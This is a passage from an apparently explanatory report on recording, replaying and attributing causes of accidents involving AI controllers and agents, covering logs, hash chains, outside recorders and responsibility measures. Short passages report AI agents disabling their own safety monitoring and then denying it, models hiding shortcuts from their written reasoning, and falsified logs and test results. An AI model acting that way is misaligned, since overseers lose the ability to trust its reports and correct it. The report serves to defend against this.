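| One camera, uncompressed | 3.3 GB | 9.6 TB |

A one-terabyte drive would hold almost four years of the 200 signals. Memory that survives a crash costs more than an ordinary drive, but 240 kB is too little for the price of storage to justify keeping only two seconds of basic signals.

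A system can also use less storage for a language model's context by saving only the text added at each step. If each decision adds 4 kB, the daily total falls from 3.5 GB to about 35 MB.

Video is harder to reduce because compression discards detail. A person can still recognise a stopped car in the compressed picture, but the model's input was slightly different, and that difference could change a close decision. To repeat the decision exactly, an investigator needs the uncompressed input, at least for the crucial seconds. Saving it after software has shrunk it to the size the model uses would take less storage.

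### What replay can prove

An investigator can check the records by running the controller's model again, unchanged, on the recorded inputs. If it produces the same command, the records contain what determined the decision. If the command differs, something in the records is missing or wrong, such as an input, a setting or the software version.

An investigator can then test what caused the command by changing one input and running the model again. If a car followed a repair seam towards a barrier, for example, the investigator can edit the seam out of the images. If the model now outputs a command to stay in the lane, the seam was a but-for cause of the bad command.

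It was not necessarily a but-for cause of the crash. A different steering command would have moved the car, and from then on the camera would have recorded views that are not in the stored images. To work out what the car would have done next, the investigator has to simulate the road, the tyres and perhaps the driver, and errors in the simulation can affect the answer.

Exact replay also requires the version of the model that made the original decisions. Retraining can change millions of the model's internal numbers, so a later version may handle the same scene well even though the earlier one did not. If a company keeps no copy of the old version, nobody can replay its decisions.

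#### Why shared servers make replay harder

Even the same model with the same inputs may give different answers on a shared server. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. A computer that keeps three significant digits would calculate:

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101

In the first line, each 0.4 is lost to rounding. In the second, the two 0.4s add up to 0.8, which rounds the total up to 101. Real computers keep many more digits, but a language model performs billions of such operations.

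A shared server saves time by grouping requests from many users into batches. The size of a batch can change the order in which the server adds numbers, which can slightly change the model's scores for possible next words. If two words have almost equal scores, that slight change can alter which one the model outputs, and everything after that word may then differ.

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) cites a test in which Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab gave a model the same prompt 1,000 times, with the software set to pick the most probable token (a word or word fragment) at each step. The model produced 80 different answers, which all agreed for the first 102 tokens and diverged at the 103rd. When they used calculation routines that give the same result whatever the batch size (the number of requests processed together), all 1,000 answers were identical.

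Researchers disagree about whether such routines are enough. Mahale recommends them as the remedy, but Du and Chen hold that running requests together breaks exact repetition even in these modes, so they run replays one at a time on an otherwise idle server. The Thinking Machines result is good evidence that the routines work on the system tested. Running replays one at a time is slower but safer for an accident investigation, where there may be only a few decisions to check. Mahale also notes that changing the graphics processor or software version can break exact repetition, so the investigator needs to know which hardware and software the original run used.

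Investigators can measure the remaining variation by replaying the decision many times without altering anything. If the command differs in 3% of those runs, a different command in 2% of altered runs is no evidence that the alteration mattered.

### Why the original randomness matters

Suppose an agent opens a drain valve if a random number between 0 and 1 falls below 0.3. On the night of an accident the number was 0.12, so the valve opened. An investigator changes something irrelevant, such as the tank's name, and runs the agent again with fresh random numbers. The valve stays shut 70% of the time, which makes the name seem important. If the investigator reuses the original 0.12, the valve opens again, correctly showing that the name had no effect.

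Next, the investigator corrects a false level reading, and the agent's threshold falls from 0.3 to 0.05. The original number, 0.12, is now above the threshold, so the valve stays shut. The false reading was therefore a but-for cause of the valve opening that night. If the original number had been 0.03, the valve would have opened either way, and the false reading would not have been a but-for cause, even though it would still have made the accident six times more likely.

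An investigator without the original number could run both versions many times and compare how often the valve opened. This would show that the reading affected the risk and the name did not, but not whether the reading caused the valve to open that night.

Mahale found the same problem in a simulated chain of four decisions, two of which had no influence on the outcome. When he changed one decision and redrew the later random numbers, one of those two appeared to have exactly the same effect as the most important decision. When he kept the original numbers, its measured effect was zero. The most important decision also had a measured effect of zero in about one run in ten, because its direct and indirect effects cancelled out, so a zero doesn't prove that a decision was harmless.

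Mahale wants each random number to come from a key that depends only on the run, the step and the repetition, so that the tenth step gets the same number whatever happened in the first nine. If the numbers were saved in a simple list instead, an altered run that used one extra number early on would give every later decision the wrong one. He says this requirement adds no burden at design time but cannot be added afterwards.

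Even with the original random number, investigators may not be able to tell what a language model would have done with a different input. Mahale simulated an altered input that shifted 18% of the probability from some words to others. Reusing the original number picked the same word 63% of the time with a vocabulary of 32 words, but only 0.4% of the time in the worst case with 100,000 words. The match can fail because adding probability near the start of a long list shifts the range of random numbers assigned to every later word. A method that compares the full probabilities before and after the change picked the same word 82% of the time in every test, but it needs the original probabilities as well as the original number. Mahale tested it on artificial probabilities, not on a working language model.

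### Mahale's specification

Mahale's specification has 12 requirements, grouped into levels that build on one another. He wrote it for AI agents whose decisions the European Union regulates, such as those that assess credit, not specifically for machines.

| Level | What the record must add | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A description of the system, and whatever events its provider chooses to log | Monitoring the system as a whole |
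| 1 | The order and type of every step, its inputs and outputs, and a fixed rule that defines the outcome | Reconstructing what happened |
| 2 | The key to the original randomness, the probabilities at each choice, the software and hardware versions, whether each tool is safe to run again, and the outside conditions that tools read | Running the decision again with one step changed |
| 3 | Logs kept as long as the system's documentation, a way to join records held by different companies, and results reported with their direction and the number of cases that had to be excluded | Challenging the attribution |

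Mahale considers the move from level 1 to level 2 the important one, because most existing monitoring tools stop at level 1. Six of the requirements add only labels and structure to the log. Saving the probabilities takes by far the most storage. For a model that has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, stores each probability in 2 bytes and writes 500 tokens per decision, saving every probability would take 100 MB per decision, or 864 GB a day at one decision every ten seconds. Mahale would accept a summary that preserves the necessary information. An investigator who can replay the model exactly could also recalculate the probabilities.

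Some of the requirements suit physical equipment well. The rule for tools stops an investigator from opening a real valve during a replay. The fixed outcome rule could be "the room exceeded 30°C", which needs no second model to judge. But the specification doesn't require independent feedback from an actuator. A physical system would need to record that feedback as well, since a tool may report "valve closed" just because it sent the command.

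No provider has yet tried to meet the specification, and Mahale estimated its costs by reasoning, not measurement. The specification identifies what his calculations need, which is a good reason to save those items, but it does not show that investigators would reach correct answers with them.

### A model's own account

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act and can explain their actions afterwards. Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues note in *On robots with reasoning capabilities and human-like appearance and behaviour* that robots can now produce detailed accounts of their own behaviour and of other people's. A robot might therefore give a fluent account of what its operator did wrong.

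A language model's written reason for a command is weak evidence of why it gave that command, because nothing guarantees that the text matches the calculation that produced the command. A fixed-rule robot can log the condition that triggered its decision, such as "obstacle detected". *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) predicted that recording a robot's internal ethical reasoning would let investigators discover exactly why it had decided wrongly. That is realistic if the reasoning follows written rules, but much less so if it consists of a learned model's internal numbers.

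Training could make the problem worse. If a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model might learn to stop mentioning shortcuts but keep taking them. Its reasoning would then look better but be a less reliable record.

The share of shortcuts that a model leaves out of its written reasoning can substantially affect an investigation. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model took a shortcut, and that it never mentions a shortcut it did not take. If it leaves 10% of its shortcuts unmentioned, finding no mention of a shortcut in its reasoning lowers the chance that it took one to about 9%. If it leaves 40% unmentioned, the chance is still about 29%. An investigator will seldom know the share for a particular controller.

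The reasoning a model wrote before acting is still worth saving. It was part of the context when the model chose the command, so an exact replay must include it. Investigators can also use it to decide what to test. If the model wrote that a room was empty, they can remove that note and see whether the command changes. An explanation written after the accident could not have influenced the command, so it deserves less weight.

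### What regulators and engineers have adopted

Automated vehicles have the most developed recording standards. SAE International's *Best Practice for Data Collection for Automated Driving System Dedicated Vehicles* recommends 39 data elements, covering what the driving system "saw" and "did". The engineering association IEEE (2023) later published standard 1616.1, a voluntary standard that defines a recorder of time-stamped flags for automated driving. Its data elements cover Levels 3 to 5, in which the system does all the driving while it is engaged. They don't cover BlueCruise, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which are all Level 2 systems.

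Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, describe the flags that would matter most to an investigator. These record whether the automated system was in control, whether it asked a person to take over, and whether it had detected a collision or serious failure. They also note that ordinary event data recorders typically save data only in crashes severe enough to set off an airbag, so a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist may leave no record.

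In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The preparatory work included requirements for a recorder, and in April the responsible working group agreed to make camera images mandatory from 7 seconds before a trigger to 7 seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Seven seconds is an improvement on five, but the Honda in San Antonio had been in view for more than seven.

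Industrial plants have only general guidance. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which advises plant owners to keep people responsible for safety and to prepare for the AI to fail. The advice is voluntary and does not set a technical standard for what a recorder must store. The ethical black box has no legal force either.

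### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

Manufacturers object more to how often a recorder would have to save data than to the price of memory. In *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (May 2026), OICA and CLEPA, which represent carmakers and their suppliers, argue that some proposed triggers for lorries and buses are unreliable signs of a crash. They say sudden braking is too sensitive a trigger for data that a vehicle must store for several months. Ordinary hard braking could indeed fill the memory with harmless events. The groups would rely mainly on detected collisions, but a vehicle may not detect a gentle impact with a pedestrian. One compromise is to keep brief data for hard braking and full data for likely collisions. Chen and Hynd similarly tried to limit the burden by separating data investigators need from data that would merely be useful.

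Privacy is a stronger objection. A record of control status and location can show where someone drove, and cameras capture passengers and passers-by. Overwriting old data limits the risk, since a recorder that keeps only the last 30 seconds can't show earlier journeys. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let a driver see on the vehicle's display when a feature switched on and off, but restrict access to the exact times where data-protection rules require it.

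A recorder can also store a measurement instead of a picture, but investigators may then lose important evidence. In Philadelphia, the gaze record listed the driver as attentive, and only a photograph showed the dark object in her hand. Saving a few images around a crash that only authorised investigators can open would have preserved that evidence, and it is less intrusive than continuous video.

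Companies also want to protect their models and software, but investigators seldom need to publish either. The UN guidance calls for recorder data to be available through an interface that follows a public standard, which doesn't expose the model. With such an interface, police would not need a special tool from the supplier, which they did need for Ford's driver-monitoring module.

Replay requires access to the model, but the company need not hand over a copy. Mahale would let a provider record a digital fingerprint of each input and output, as long as it keeps the originals and can produce them later. A company could likewise log a fingerprint of its model and keep the original. An outside examiner could then run the model in the company's laboratory, check its fingerprint against the one in the machine's log, and publish only the relevant inputs and the resulting commands. This would keep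 the design confidential, but it works only if the company could not have changed the log after the accident.

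## What makes a record trustworthy?

Even if a company keeps every record an investigator needs, others may object that it could have changed them. A court or an insurer will want to know who could have written, altered or deleted any entry in a log. In the Key Largo case, for example, the two sides argued over whether someone at Tesla had deleted the missing crash file.

### Signatures, hash chains and Merkle trees

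A digital signature links an entry to its author. The signer has two matching numbers, called keys, and keeps one private while publishing the other. Software combines the private key with the entry to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. If a single character of the entry changes, the check fails. In Du and Chen's proposed system, every planner, robot controller and human supervisor signs its own messages, so a robot can't issue a command in a supervisor's name.

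A signature protects only its own entry, so someone could still remove a whole entry. A hash chain makes such a removal detectable. It uses a hash function to calculate a short fingerprint from each new entry and the previous fingerprint. Investigators use the same kind of fingerprint to check a controller's program.

Suppose the log of the overheated server room has three entries: a command of 15%, a valve position of 15% and a temperature of 38°C. A toy hash function might be:

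fingerprint = last three digits of (31 × previous fingerprint + 17 × value)

The chain starts from 0. Later, someone changes the command to 100% to make the valve look jammed.

| Entry | Original value | Original fingerprint | Altered value | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Command | 15 | 255 | 100 | 700 |
| 2. Valve position | 15 | 160 | 15 | 955 |
| 3. Temperature | 38 | 606 | 38 | 251 |

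Changing only the first value changed all three fingerprints. With this toy rule, a patient person could find other values that also end in 606. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody has published a practical way to do that.

Someone who controls the whole log can still change the first entry and recalculate everything after it. The new chain, ending in 251, is consistent, so only a person who already has the original 606 can tell that it is false. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorisation system for AI agents that lets operators guard against this by storing the latest fingerprint in an outside system that does not allow overwriting.

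A Merkle tree combines fingerprints in pairs, which lets an investigator check one entry without having the whole log. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, define such trees for public logs of website security certificates. If a, b and c are the fingerprints of the three entries, the tree is:

g = hash(a, b)

root = hash(g, c)

To check the command, an investigator calculates a from the entry, combines it with b to get g, combines g with c, and compares the result with the root. The investigator needs b and c but not the other two entries. This saves little in such a short log, but doubling a log's length adds only one fingerprint to the check. *Right to History* (2026) cites a calculation that a log of 80 million events needs only 3 kB of proof. A similar check can show that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's, in the same order.

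These tools can show that the holder of a particular key signed an entry, that the recorder added the entries in a certain order, and that nobody has changed them since an outsider received the root. That order may differ from the order of events if a message reached the recorder late. Proving the date requires a time stamp from an outside service, because the device's clock may be wrong.

### False and missing entries

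A log can pass all these checks and still be false. If the heating controllers in Lviv had signed their readings, the signatures would have been valid even though the readings were false and the water was cold.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with coding agents. An agent's harness, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools, usually also writes the log. The researchers gave one harness a hash chain and made it falsify its log as it ran. The harness left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and invented a sentence in 14 others. The chain passed its check all 28 times, because nobody had changed the log after the harness wrote it.

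Logs can also lose entries without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, saved incomplete records in 19 of 28 runs. If a model sent several tool calls in one reply, for example, the harness rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. An accident investigator would not learn what the model had tried to do.

Careful readers often miss changes to a record. When Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records, a panel of human readers flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals. The best AI reader flagged 49% and 5%, respectively. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes a sealed log for agents, but the log protects only events that reach the recorder, and completeness is not one of its goals.

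### A recorder outside the controller

Dai and colleagues also placed a second recorder outside the harness to log its messages to and from the model and, separately, every process that started and every file that changed on the computer. Comparing this outside log with the harness's own shows which entries the harness left out and which it may have invented. The comparison exposed all 28 falsified runs. In a stricter test, with the rules fixed before the runs began, it caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

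Another of their experiments shows why the recorder also needs data from the equipment's side. A program changed a failed software test result to a pass before it reached the model or the harness's log, so the log and the record of the model's messages contained the same false result. But the outside recorder had also saved the test's own status code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where the program altered a result.

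The equivalent in a physical system is to record at the actuator. Suppose a faulty controller logs a command of 100% but sends the valve 15%. A recorder that copies the controller's log will store 100%, and the valve will look jammed. A recorder with its own connections to the valve's input and to a position sensor on its stem will store 15% for both.

The recorder also needs its own power supply and clock, and the controller must not be able to change the recorder's settings or erase its data. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring and that one of them had then denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

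The *Hearsay* results are strong evidence for a separate recorder, but they come from coding tasks of at most seven minutes. On physical equipment, two sensors may disagree slightly even when neither record has been falsified, so investigators would have to decide how large a mismatch is suspicious. The storage required is modest. The outside log needed to be only 1.08 times the size of the records it checked, although the version built for the study took up 2.78 times as much space. *Hearsay* also examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none keeps a record that outsiders can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

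### Aircraft flight recorders

Aviation investigators have faced the same problem with a conventional hydraulic system. On September 8, 1994, USAir Flight 427, a Boeing 737, crashed near Pittsburgh, killing all 132 people on board. Its rudder, the hinged panel on the tail, had swung fully to the left. Either a pilot had pressed the left pedal or the rudder had moved against the pilots' command.

The flight recorder on USAir Flight 427 stored only 11 types of data, and Lopez reported for FlightGlobal that these did not include the positions of the control surfaces. Boeing told investigators that the data was "inadequate to prove definitive events", according to AVweb's *USAir 427*. The inquiry became the NTSB's longest aviation investigation up to that time. The NTSB's *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain, USAir Flight 427, Boeing 737-300, N513AU* concludes that a valve jammed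 and the rudder most likely moved opposite to the pilots' command.

The NTSB found that such a jam might leave no obvious physical evidence, so the wreckage could not show whether one had occurred. Investigators relied on simulations, the cockpit voice recording and evidence about how pilots behave. That evidence did not support the idea that the crew had held the left pedal down for more than 20 seconds, until impact. With separate records of the pedals and the rudder, investigators could have compared the two directly.

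US rules now require airliners to record pedal input, rudder position and autopilot status separately, according to eCFR's *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes* (2026). Boeing 737s built after August 18, 2000 must also record the force on the pedals and the commands from the yaw damper, which moves the rudder automatically to steady the aircraft. Airlines must keep 25 hours of data. After a serious accident that ends the flight, they must remove the recorder and keep its data for at least 60 days.

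The NTSB asked for better recorders on 737s by the end of 1995, but the aviation regulator gave airlines until August 2001 and required less data than the NTSB wanted.

Access to sound and video is more restricted. U.S. law bars the NTSB from publishing cockpit recordings but requires it to release the relevant parts of the transcript. A party to a lawsuit can obtain a recording only if a judge reviews it privately and finds that the available transcript is not enough for a fair trial. The court must then limit who receives the recording, and seal it if it becomes evidence. Similar rules could protect the privacy of people filmed by a car's cabin camera without leaving the manufacturer in sole control of the images.

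### Proving which model was running

Investigators can replay a decision only if they know exactly which model made it. A version number is weak evidence, because a company may change a setting without changing the number. A fingerprint of the model's file is much stronger evidence, because it covers all the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

The weights are only part of the controller. Zhao (2026) proposes checking the log of a run against the documented versions of the model, the descriptions of its tools, and controls such as approval steps (*Auditable Claims about AI Agents*). For a machine, the check should also cover sensor calibration, speed limits and the software that prepares images for the model.

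Software companies can sign their releases, and tools such as in-toto and Sigstore help others check where a file came from. *NovaFabric* (2026), which proposes a system for sealing and replaying agent runs, points out that these tools certify files, not what happened when a system ran. A valid signature on version 12 shows that the maker released it, but not that a particular car was running it at 14:03. To prove that, the car must fingerprint its software as it loads, sign the fingerprint with a key in a protected chip, and send the signed fingerprint to the recorder.

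Remote updates can undermine proof of which software was running during an accident. If a car crashes on Monday and installs an update on Tuesday, an examiner who inspects it on Wednesday will find a valid fingerprint, but for the wrong software version. Another car of the same model may not help, because companies often send an update to a small share of vehicles first. When the AI model runs on a company's servers, a change may leave no trace on the machine. The recorder therefore needs to store when each version became active, not just when it arrived.

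Investigators can also check which version of the controller was running by replaying recorded inputs through a copy and comparing its commands with the recorded ones. Suppose an update changed 5% of the controller's commands. The old and new versions would still give the same command for 95% of inputs, so one match is weak evidence. The wrong version would match 100 independent commands only about 0.6% of the time. Successive commands in a control loop are not independent, so an investigator should choose examples from different situations.

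### Custody after an incident

Ordinary actions after an accident can destroy evidence, and some of the precautions conflict.

| Risk | Precaution | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory disappears when the power goes off | Copy it first, or keep the device powered | A running device may overwrite older data |
| A remote update or command changes the device | Disconnect it from networks | This may interrupt the upload of the only outside copy |
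| A server deletes old files automatically | Ask the company at once to suspend deletion | The company has to comply |
| Starting the device changes its storage | Copy the storage without starting the device | This does not recover working memory |
| One side opens the device alone | Let all sides attend, and log every step and handover | This takes time and money |

When to cut the power depends on where the important evidence is. If it exists only in working memory, cutting the power before collecting it is a serious mistake, but if the device has already saved it to permanent storage, keeping the device running may be riskier than shutting it down.

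A forensic copy includes every bit of the storage, even space marked as free, which is where the Key Largo file survived. The examiner immediately computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the copy so that each side can later prove it is working from the same data. The maker may have to supply the tool for reading the copy, but the maker's technicians should not be alone with the original.

Philip Koopman advised in Insurance Journal that after a serious Tesla crash, the owner should make sure nobody touches the computer and document who has its internal memory card. The card can hold data going back to the day of purchase, but its proprietary format makes the data very hard to extract. Mike Nelson, the lawyer who spoke with him, advised owners to ask their insurer to hold the car until they know what happened. In a plant that has to restart, engineers can install a spare controller and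 keep the original, as long as someone copies the original's memory before disconnecting it.

### Remaining gaps and shared copies

A record misses any influence that bypasses it, such as a supervisor's spoken instruction or one robot pushing a pallet into another's path. Du and Chen measured this gap in simulations by moving 31% of the coordination outside the recorded messages. On their scale from 0 to 1, 0.157 of the responsibility went undetected, although the system never assigned too much to anyone.

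Du and Chen also assume that nobody steals a signing key. A thief with a valid key can write entries that look genuine. Outside copies of the root limit the damage, because someone who steals a key in June can't insert an entry into May's log if others already hold May's final root.

Sharing roots also protects against a company that controls the whole log. Du and Chen would give the same root to every company that might be blamed, and to the insurer and the regulator. Each root is 32 bytes, so storing one a minute takes only 46 kB a day. The holders need to compare their copies, because a dishonest log operator could show different versions to different people, as Laurie and colleagues warn. The holders can use a root to detect a missing or altered entry, but not to restore the original.

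A deleted entry can be recovered only if someone outside the company holds a full copy. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that even if a log only allows additions, people still have to trust its operator. An independent custodian, such as a regulator or a specialist company, could solve that problem but would cost much more. The 200 signals in the earlier storage example take up 690 MB a day per vehicle, so 100,000 vehicles would send the custodian 69 TB a day. Sending only a 30-second recording after each incident would take 240 kB per incident, but would miss any incident the vehicle failed to detect.

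A custodian would also hold many journey records and images that hackers might want. Encryption can reduce the risk if reading a file requires keys from two organisations. *aiAuthZ* describes a way to destroy the contents of old entries while keeping the chain of fingerprints valid. This protects privacy, but nobody can recover the contents if they are needed later.

Some systems already have a second copy of the record. When Dai and colleagues asked a model provider for its stored copies of 708 calls, all matched the outside recorder's exactly. A factory that uses another company's model could check its own log against such copies, although a match would not prove which weights produced the messages. If one company makes the car, trains the model and runs the servers, its extra copies are not an independent check.

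## How is responsibility divided when several causes combine?

Even with a complete and trustworthy record, investigators still need a rule for deciding which of the recorded events caused the harm. The usual rule, the but-for test, works for most accidents but gives poor answers for some that machines can easily produce.

### Three cases that defeat the but-for test

Suppose a factory vehicle normally moves slowly through a corridor. Two planning programs each order it to speed up, and either order alone is enough to make it hit a worker. Neither order passes the but-for test, because the other would still have caused the collision without it. Yet the worker would have been safe if neither order had been sent.

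In a server room, controller A orders a cooling valve to close, and it closes. Two seconds later, controller B sends the same order, which has no effect because the valve is already shut. The room overheats. Without A's order, B's would have closed the valve two seconds later and the room would have overheated anyway. A's order therefore fails the but-for test even though it closed the valve.

Suppose a worker walks into a robot's work area, the supervising program fails to send a stop order, and the robot's arm hits the worker. The program's failure passes the but-for test, because a stop order would have prevented the injury. But a stop order from any other program on the network, or from a manager at home with remote access, would also have prevented it, so their failures pass the test too. Only a rule about whose job it was to stop the robot distinguishes the supervising program from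 the others. Software that tests for causes by deleting log entries one at a time and rerunning the events will also miss the failure, because the log has no entry for an order that nobody sent.

### Two better definitions of cause

The legal scholar Richard Wright set out an alternative, the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, in a 1985 article on tort law. Under this test, an event is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that were together enough to produce the harm but would not have been enough without it.

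In the corridor, A's order, the worker's presence and a working motor were together enough for a collision. The worker's presence and the motor would not have been enough on their own, so A's order is a cause. B's order is a cause for the same reason. In the server room, B's order could not have closed the valve because it was already closed when the order arrived, so only A's order is a cause.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition that software can apply. It needs a model with a variable for each event and an equation for how each variable depends on the others. In the version that Halpern published as *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), a set of events X is a cause of a harm if:

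1. The events in X and the harm all happened.
2. For some set of other variables, W, changing X while holding W at its actual values would have prevented the harm.
3. No smaller part of X meets the second condition.

If X is a single event and W is empty, this is the ordinary but-for test. In the corridor, changing A's order alone doesn't prevent the collision, but changing both orders does. The cause is therefore the pair of orders, and each order is part of it. Halpern notes that what people ordinarily call a cause is often only part of a cause under this definition.

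The server room example shows why W is useful. Suppose W contains one variable, whether B's order moved the valve, and we hold it at its actual value of "no". If we then remove A's order, the valve stays open and the room stays cool. A's order is therefore a cause by itself, and B's order is not part of any cause.

That result depends on what the investigator includes in the model. If the model had included only the two orders and the overheating, it would have been identical to the model of the corridor, and the definition would have treated A and B alike. The model also has to include which order moved the valve, and the investigator can learn that only from a time-stamped record of the valve's position.

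The two definitions often agree. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, gives conditions under which a version of the NESS test matches the Halpern-Pearl definition, and these conditions hold in all the examples Halpern and Pearl had considered. He also argues that equations alone are not enough, so he adds defaults, which describe what normally happens. Defaults help with the missing stop order, because a supervising program normally sends one and a manager at home does not. But Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition of cause is the right one, and he hopes at best to show that a definition is useful.

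### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern made causation a matter of degree in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). If a candidate wins an election 6–5, changing any one winning vote would change the result, so each of those voters has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes would have to change before a single vote could decide the result, so *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) calculates each voter's responsibility as 1/6.

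Du and Chen use this measure in Audita, their auditing system:

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (|X| + |W|)

X is the set of events that make up the cause, W is the set of variables held at their actual values, and the bars mean the number of items in each set. A participant whose messages appear in several causes gets the highest of those causes' scores.

For the two speed orders, X contains both orders and W is empty, so each order scores 1 ÷ (2 + 0) = 1/2.

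For the valve, X contains A's order and W contains one variable, so A's order scores 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 1/2, while B's scores 0. A score of 1/2 seems too low for the only order that moved the valve. Audita is designed to avoid this by first discarding any command whose effect never reached the harm. After B's order is removed from the model, W can be empty and A's order scores 1.

In the robot's work area, the missing stop order and the command that moved the arm each have a degree of responsibility of 1, because changing either would have prevented the injury. These degrees add up to 2, so they are not shares of a whole. The jury in the Key Largo case could not have used this formula to divide fault between the driver and Tesla, because their percentages had to total 100.

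The score can also be uncertain. If someone deletes B's speed order from the log, Audita reports A's responsibility as a range from 1/2 to 1, because A's order might have been the only one.

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person could expect to have, given what they knew. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) illustrates this with a firing squad of ten marksmen, where only one has a live bullet and nobody knows who. The marksman with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but all ten have a blame of 1/10. Similarly, an operator who opens a valve because a broken gauge shows a safe pressure may have a responsibility of 1 for the spill and a blame close to 0.

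### Measuring one step's effect by replay

The arithmetic behind Mahale's simulated chain of four decisions shows why replay can give misleading scores. Each step has a value of 0 or 1. Steps 1, 2 and 3 are coin flips. Step 2 looks something up, and step 4 acts on it by copying step 2's value 90% of the time and doing the opposite otherwise. Steps 1 and 3 have no influence on anything:

outcome = 0.5 × step 2 + 0.5 × step 4

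In the original run the values were 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the outcome was 1. To measure a step's effect, Mahale redraws that step at random many times and subtracts 1 from the average outcome. The measured effect depends on how he treats the later steps.

| Step redrawn | Later steps use fresh random numbers | Later steps reuse the original random numbers | Later steps stay at their original values |
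|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no influence) | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (lookup) | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 3 (no influence) | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 (action) | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With fresh random numbers, redrawing step 1 also redraws steps 2 and 4. Those steps then average 0.5, and so does the outcome. Redrawing step 2 also gives an average outcome of 0.5, so a step that did nothing gets the same score as the decisive one. Mahale proves that this tie occurs on every run of the chain. Reusing the original random numbers removes the tie, because redrawing step 1 then changes nothing else.

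The reverse error happens in the one run in ten when step 4 does the opposite of step 2. The outcome is 0.5 whether step 2 is 1 and step 4 is 0, or the other way round, so step 2 scores exactly zero even with the original random numbers. Step 2 did affect the outcome, but step 4 cancelled the effect. If step 4 stays at its original value of 0, changing step 2 from 1 to 0 lowers the outcome from 0.5 to 0. Halpern's definition can detect this influence because it lets us hold step 4 fixed as part of W.

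The cancellation is exact, giving a score of zero, only when the two weights are equal. Partial cancellation occurs more generally. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, for example, step 2 would score −0.1 in such a run, compared with −0.3 when step 4 is held fixed.

A zero may also mean that the replay measured nothing. If a step always produces the same output, redrawing it shows no effect, however important the step was. This is always the case with fixed-rule controllers, so to test one, an investigator has to force a different command instead of redrawing the step.

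Sound methods can pick out different steps. Mahale compared his measure with Jaineet Shah's rule, which picks the latest step that still has a detectable effect. Shah's rule picked step 4 in all 60 test runs, but with the original random numbers, step 2 had the largest effect in 52 of them. Shah's rule finds the point at which the outcome became fixed, while Mahale's measure finds the choice that made the difference. An accident report that names one step should explain which of these it means.

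### Can a language model find the culprit?

Replay is not always possible, so researchers have tested whether a language model can identify which agent caused a failure by reading a log. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failures in 127 systems, none of which controlled physical equipment. In each system, several language-model agents had worked together on a question that required skills such as searching the web or reading files.

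Three experts read the logs and labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. This took them about 84 hours in total, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before they discussed them. Zhang and colleagues then used three methods to have GPT-4o identify the agent and step.

| Method | How the model reads the log | Right agent | Right step |
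|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | Reads everything, then names an agent and a step | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | Reads from the start and stops at the first mistake it finds | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | Repeatedly chooses the half that contains the mistake | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | Not applicable | 20.6% | 11.6% |

These are averages over four conditions: automatically generated and hand-built systems, each with and without the correct answer to the original question. The 53.5% result for agents and the 14.2% result for steps come from different methods. The method best at naming the agent did worse than random guessing at finding the step.

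A model can identify the agent at fault partly by luck. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o identified the right agent in 59.8% of the hand-built cases but the right step in only 6.9%.

Newer models do much better. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, had Claude Opus 5 draw a map of how each agent's output affected later ones, then trace the failure backwards through it. On the automatically generated systems, whose logs have at most ten steps, it found the right agent in 71.2% of cases and the right step in 55.2%. On the hand-built system, whose logs have up to 130 steps, the figures were 63.8% and 29.3%. Most of the improvement came from the newer model rather than the map. When Opus 5 read the whole log of an automatically generated system without a map, it found the right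 step in 46.4% of cases, compared with 13.5% for GPT-4o in 2025.

#### Problems with the labels

A benchmark score means little if the labels are doubtful. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who independently labelled 289 similar logs disagreed about which step had failed in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might think that an agent should have searched the web first, while another would accept writing code first. The paper concludes that earlier benchmarks made language models look worse than they are. That is probably right, but Opus 5's large lead over GPT-4o on the same labels suggests that weak models also contributed to the low scores.

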